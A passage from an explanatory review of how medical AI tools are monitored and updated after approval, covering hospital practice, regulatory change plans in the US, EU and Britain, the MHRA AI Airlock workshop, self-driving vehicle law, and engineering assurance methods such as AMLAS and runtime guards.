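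The researchers also noticed hospitals moving from single tools to platforms that host several. Stand-alone products struggle to be viable because buying, installing and evaluating each one separately is so expensive, and a platform spreads the cost. A platform could also make monitoring cheaper, though a fault in it might affect every tool it hosts.

Williams, Anderson and their colleagues say that a tool becomes "domesticated" as it moves into everyday care. They recommend "biographical" research, which follows a tool over several years and at several sites, because a study of one hospital at one time misses changes over time and differences between sites. This adds to the idea of whole-life assurance, because a manufacturer can measure a tool's sensitivity before sale but cannot find out in advance how staff at a particular hospital will use its output, or whether they will still check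 it two years later.

### Who does the monitoring

Anderson next studied who in a hospital collects this evidence. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in the US and UK between March 2024 and March 2025, most of them radiologists, medical physicists and other clinical scientists. Radiology was a natural focus because, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, it accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026.

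The interviewees' 15 institutions chose and checked AI tools in very different ways. Some had committees that tested each product on local data, while others had no policy in force. This was as true in Britain, with its National Health Service, as in the US.

Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a tool will work well on a particular hospital's patients, but some buyers don't know this. One British scientist described a radiologist who had already put several AI tools into use and had assumed that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, was such a guarantee.

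Hospitals that wanted to test a tool first could run it in "shadow mode", the silent trial that the Regulatory Horizons Council had described in 2022. Several interviewees said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trials. British procurement rules also made trials difficult, because buyers had to score the evidence suppliers sent and had no real way to try the product on their own data. In *Towards experimental implementations*, Kannelønning, Grisot and Williams studied a Norwegian hospital trust that took a more flexible route. The trust bought AI tools through a "competitive dialogue", in which the buyer discusses its needs with suppliers before they make final bids.

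Almost all the interviewees agreed that the clinician who uses a tool is responsible for what happens to the patient, but they disagreed about who should check the tool's performance over time. Some named individual departments, others the NHS or an independent body. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to do it and trusted the vendors to report. Elsewhere, volunteers did the work, sometimes medical students or junior doctors on temporary contracts. Ganesh and colleagues warn that clinicians could end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

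Some of the drawbacks would not appear in any accuracy figure. One British radiologist had heard of a case in which an AI tool reported a brain haemorrhage and the radiologist on duty saw none. The treating doctor insisted on a second opinion, so the radiologist on duty had to phone a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night.

The sample is small. All but one of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise, so conditions at poorer hospitals are probably worse. The study is still a useful check on the 2023 proposals. The 2022 workshops had called for a clear division of duties between developers and users, but two to three years later these hospitals had not even settled who internally should do the monitoring.

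Ganesh and colleagues suggest that central monitoring might be better at catching effects across a whole population. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a single clinic has too few cases to see bias. But a central body would not know if staff at one hospital had stopped checking the output, so it could not replace local monitoring.

### Change plans in the US, the EU and Britain

Of the three, the US has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. Congress put change plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan must list the permitted changes, include a testing protocol, and assess the changes' benefits and risks. It may include automatic updates and versions adapted to a particular site, so the guidance allows some of the continuous learning that Anderson and his co-authors wanted. But Ganesh and colleagues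 reported in 2025 that regulators were still approving only "static" systems.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar idea. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that its maker set out in advance for the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" and so do not require a new assessment. EU medical device law, which also applies to these products, still has no matching provision, so a manufacturer could satisfy the AI Act but have to ask its notified body about an update. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this to August 2028.

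Britain has made more progress on surveillance than on change plans. Rules that took effect in June 2025 require more formal surveillance planning and stricter reporting from manufacturers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change plans, but its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* acknowledges that British device regulations do not yet formally provide for them. The agency's guidance remains general and untried. Progress has been slow, given that the government decided in 2022 to allow the plans.

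### The AI Airlock workshop

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI, the kind of scheme that Li and colleagues had supported. On 11 February 2026 it held a workshop on change plans and post-market surveillance, with participants from industry, the health service, universities and regulators. The "simulation" was a roundtable exercise, so it tested possible rules rather than the products. The participants worked through three real products:

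- NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes for clinicians.
- DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps assess skin lesions for possible cancer in pharmacies.
- Eye2Gene, a research tool that combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases.

They also tried out a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is "significant" and so needs a new assessment. The user first considers whether the device's intended purpose has changed, then what has changed in the product, and finally what effect the change could have. The table gives the delegates' views on some typical cases.

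| Change | Delegates' view |
|---|---|
| Extending a tool from adults to children | Probably significant |
| Giving a professional tool to lay users | Widely seen as significant |
| Adding training data from a population already validated | Possibly not significant, depending on validation |
| Refining the instructions given to a language model | Lower risk, and may fit within a change plan |
| Replacing the underlying language model with another version | Higher risk, and usually outside a plan |
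| Reducing human oversight | More likely to be significant, but hard to classify |
| Any change that raises the device's risk class | Outside a plan |

The delegates concluded that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance. For example, a programmer can easily move a decimal point on a screen, but doing so could endanger a patient. They also agreed that small changes can add up to a large one, a problem that Feng and colleagues had simulated in 2019. The delegates agreed that a plan should specify when the total requires a new assessment, but they did not settle where that point should be.

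Each product raised a different difficulty. DeepX could not find enough British images of darker skin. To perform reliably across groups, a model may need ten times as much data as the country can supply. The company wanted a plan that would let it retrain as new data became available, possibly including foreign or synthetic images. Participants liked the principle but warned that synthetic data can amplify bias. Three years earlier, Li and colleagues had used a skin-cancer tool to illustrate the same gap.

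Each hospital will use Eye2Gene on few patients, and the genetic results that could confirm its answers may take a long time to arrive. The tool also has to cover more genes as scientists discover them. A fixed test set would gradually stop representing the cases the tool handles, but if the manufacturer changes the set, it can no longer compare the new score directly with the old one. The manufacturer could score both versions of the tool on both test sets, but it would still need confirmed cases of each new disease.

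The summarising tool was the hardest to fit into a change plan. A language model can give different summaries of the same notes, so a tester cannot just check that an update leaves the output unchanged. Testers have to look for invented facts, omissions and misplaced emphasis. A second AI model could do some of this checking, but it might miss the same errors as the first. The underlying model may come from another company, and delegates worried about such models changing in ways that nobody downstream can see.

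Clinicians review each summary before using it, but participants doubted that clinicians would keep reading carefully once they got used to the tool. The train drivers Kelly and McDermid described had similarly cancelled their warning buzzer by reflex. A manufacturer could watch for shorter review times or fewer corrections, but doctors might also read faster because the summaries had improved.

The workshop explained more fully than the 2023 papers how surveillance and change plans should work together. A plan could set a threshold, such as a fall in accuracy for one group of patients, that triggers retraining or stops further updates. It should also specify when the manufacturer must go back to an earlier version. Delegates thought a plan should not include changes that nobody can adequately monitor. This rule is sensible but demanding, given what Ganesh and colleagues had found in hospitals.

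Delegates asked the MHRA to state plainly that changes to a device's purpose or risk class fall outside a plan, and to explain when evidence from use should override a planned update. Their other requests were mostly practical, including templates, worked examples, advice on test datasets and definitions that match those of other countries. The MHRA published these requests as a record of the discussion, not as policy. The record gives no figure for how much worse an updated device may be before a regulator should step in, which the "safe harbour" of 2023 also lacked.

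### Self-driving vehicles as a comparison

Some of the American radiologists Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said they would look to the car industry to see how liability works when AI acts more independently. Anderson does not appear to have published any statement of his own on autonomous vehicles, but Britain's law on them is a useful comparison.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the decision to authorise a self-driving vehicle from the monitoring of vehicles on the road. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) shows the thinking behind this separation. John McDermid, who had written with Kelly about maintaining safety cases, was one of its expert contributors. The report proposed that the company seeking authorisation should submit a safety case covering the roads and conditions in which the vehicle would drive itself. For a vehicle with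 no driver, a separate operator would submit a safety case for the particular service. An "in-use regulator" would then review incidents and overall performance, and could order changes or, in severe cases, withdraw the authorisation.

The nearest equivalent of the operator's safety case in an English hospital is the clinical safety case. A national standard, DCB0160, requires health organisations that deploy health software to manage its clinical risks and write a safety case for their own use of it. The local evidence that Williams, Anderson and their colleagues describe would fit naturally in this document, though revising it after every update would be a lot of work for a hospital that relies on volunteers. Delegates at the Airlock workshop noted that such standards put strong duties on the hospital while device law has a different emphasis, which can leave it unclear who must keep a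 service running. Responsibility is clearer under the vehicle scheme, which makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, whereas doctors mostly assume that they will be held responsible for the AI.

Both fields have to define which updates are significant. Under the 2022 proposals, the authorisation authority would decide which changes in a vehicle's performance are significant enough to need re-authorisation before the company releases them. The UK government left the definition of "significant" to a later scheme, and delegates at the Airlock workshop disagreed over the same word.

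The Act is only partly in operation. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that a permit route for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but that nobody had used it by early September. The British company Wayve and Uber run cars in London under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. The safety principles that will guide authorisation and monitoring were still a draft in September, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Britain therefore has little experience of whether its detailed design for regulating these vehicles works.

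### Two engineering approaches

Anderson and his co-authors write mainly about regulators, companies and hospitals. They say less about how an engineer should argue that a particular model is safe. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, offer a detailed method for this, developed at the University of York and known as AMLAS. Their main example is a component that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. The method has six stages:

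1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the dangers it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole car into requirements for the model.
3. Show that the training and test data are suitable.
4. Justify the way the developers trained the model.
5. Test it on cases it has not seen before.
6. Check that it still meets the car's safety requirements once installed.

Each stage produces evidence for one part of the safety case, and a template shows how to fit that evidence into the argument. If the model misses signs in fog during testing, for example, the developers can go back, tighten the requirement and collect more foggy images.

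The York researchers agree with Anderson that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from its surroundings. In their example, a model correctly recognises a stop sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway but places it on the main carriageway, which could make the car brake suddenly in fast traffic. A test that counted only correctly named signs would score this as a success.

AMLAS differs from Anderson's work in how it treats later changes to a model. It mainly covers models that developers train before use, so its safety case describes a particular version. After retraining, an engineer would presumably have to repeat at least the later stages. The method is therefore a good source of material for a change plan, which needs this kind of testing protocol, but it does not solve the problem of a model that changes faster than anyone can assemble the evidence. The University of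 York's *Research papers* include a July 2025 version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to avoid having to trust the model. They argue that, for serious risks, assurance means showing that harmful failures are very rare, perhaps fewer than one per million demands on the system. Testing alone cannot easily show this, because 95% confidence in that rate would require about three million consecutive tests without a failure, and testing would have to start again if the model changed. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with a detailed understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

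They recommend surrounding the AI with "guards", simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. Engineers can build some guards by conventional methods and assure them to a high standard. Several layers of protection then make the whole system safe even if the AI is unreliable.

This approach could make updates much easier. If the safety argument depends on the guard, a company can retrain the model without undermining the argument, as long as the guard can handle whatever the new version does. Anderson and his co-authors instead try to control how far the model may change.

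It is hard to find a guard that does not need AI itself. A simple program can stop a car from exceeding a speed limit, but a guard that keeps the car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some trust in the AI is unavoidable in such cases, and suggest using different kinds of sensors and models, which are less likely to fail together.

Medical diagnosis is harder still, because no simple calculation can confirm that a scan shows no cancer. A screening tool that misses one cancer in ten fails far more often than Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind. The usual safeguard is a doctor. Delegates at the Airlock workshop worried that doctors become less attentive as they get used to the tool, and a hospital can find out whether this happens only by watching how its own staff use it.
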